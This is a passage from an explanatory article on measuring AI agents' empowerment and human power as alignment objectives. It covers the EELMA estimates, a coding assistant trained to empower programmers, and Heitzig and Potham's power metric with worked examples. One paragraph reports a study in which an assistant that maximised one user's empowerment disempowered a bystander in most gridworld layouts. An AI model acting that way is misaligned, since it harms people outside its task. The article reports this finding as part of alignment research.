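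The researchers tested EELMA, their method for estimating empowerment, in a five-by-five gridworld and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving different-sized disks between three rods. They collected 800 runs with two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with values computed directly. In the gridworld, an agent walled in by fixed boxes had the least empowerment, one with an open route had more, and one that could push the boxes had the most. In the Tower of Hanoi, positions with the disks spread out scored higher than those with every disk on one rod.

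Song and colleagues also found that empowerment correlated strongly with average task success, both in these games and in tests of web browsing and tool use. This supports the idea that a measure with no goal in its formula can track how well an agent does across many goals.

But the agents' goals can affect their scores. An agent that always took the same action in a given state would score zero by this formula, however much it could do, because knowing its action would add nothing to the prediction. In the gridworld, the agents' actions varied partly because the researchers gave them randomly chosen target squares. With different targets, the same model in the same grid could get a different score. Song and colleagues also inferred everything from behaviour, although a language model can answer questions. Neither they nor the researchers who built the gridworlds asked an agent what it counts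 as an impact.

### Measuring the power of people

Other researchers want AI systems to increase human power without guessing what people want. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this idea to a coding assistant. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation of a program whose probability under a language model stays above a threshold. Predictable code involves few real choices, so the programmer reaches the important decisions sooner. The method does not try to infer the programmer's goal, but it still depends on ordinary human goals, because the language model's predictions reflect what people usually write.

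Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, make their choices about goals explicit. In their model, a goal is a set of outcomes that a person might want, and V is the probability that the person would achieve it. They define a person's power as

W = log₂ (sum of V^ζ over all possible goals)

With ζ equal to 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in total, can achieve each outcome with probability 1/2 and has log₂(4 × (1/2)²), or 0 bits. With ζ equal to 1, both would have 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham chose a value above 1 because they want an AI system to reduce uncertainty.

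The list of goals matters as much as the formula. Veto Travel lets customers rule out one of four destinations, and Favourite Travel lets them make one more likely. If each goal is to visit one particular place, Favourite Travel gives customers 0 bits of power and Veto Travel about −1.2. If each goal is to visit any of three places, Veto Travel gives them 2 bits and Favourite Travel about 1.5. Both lists satisfy Heitzig and Potham's requirement that every course of events must fulfil some goal, but they produce opposite rankings.

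V also accounts for human error, so more options do not always mean more power. If a person picks what they want with reliability β, the best menu length is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). When β is 3 and ζ is 2, the best menu has about 19 options, and a longer one would lower the person's power. Plain empowerment has no such limit, so a system that maximised it would offer as many options as it could.

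Heitzig and Potham tested the whole method in a small gridworld where a locked door stood between a human and the square the human wanted to reach. The robot did not know which square that was, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. It maximised human power "softly", usually choosing the best action but sometimes choosing others. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The robot did not need to know the real goal because opening the door helps with so many of the possible ones.

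The test included only one human, so it could not show what happens when people's interests conflict. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested an assistant that maximised one user's empowerment while a second person, a bystander, was present. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 gridworld layouts. An assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment left the bystander better off in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. In one layout, it avoided disempowering the bystander but significantly reduced the user's empowerment and reward.

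Adding up people's power lets one person's gain fully offset another's loss, which Heitzig and Potham wanted to avoid. For each person they compute 2^−W, where W is the person's power in bits, and their system acts to keep the total low. This number is larger for people with less power. Suppose two people each have 1 bit, so the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. An event then leaves one of them with a single certain outcome (0 bits) and gives the other a choice of 1,024 outcomes (10 bits). The sum of their power rises from 2 bits to 10, but Heitzig and Potham's total rises to just over 1, and it would stay above 1 however much power the second person gained. Their system would therefore count the event as a loss of human power.
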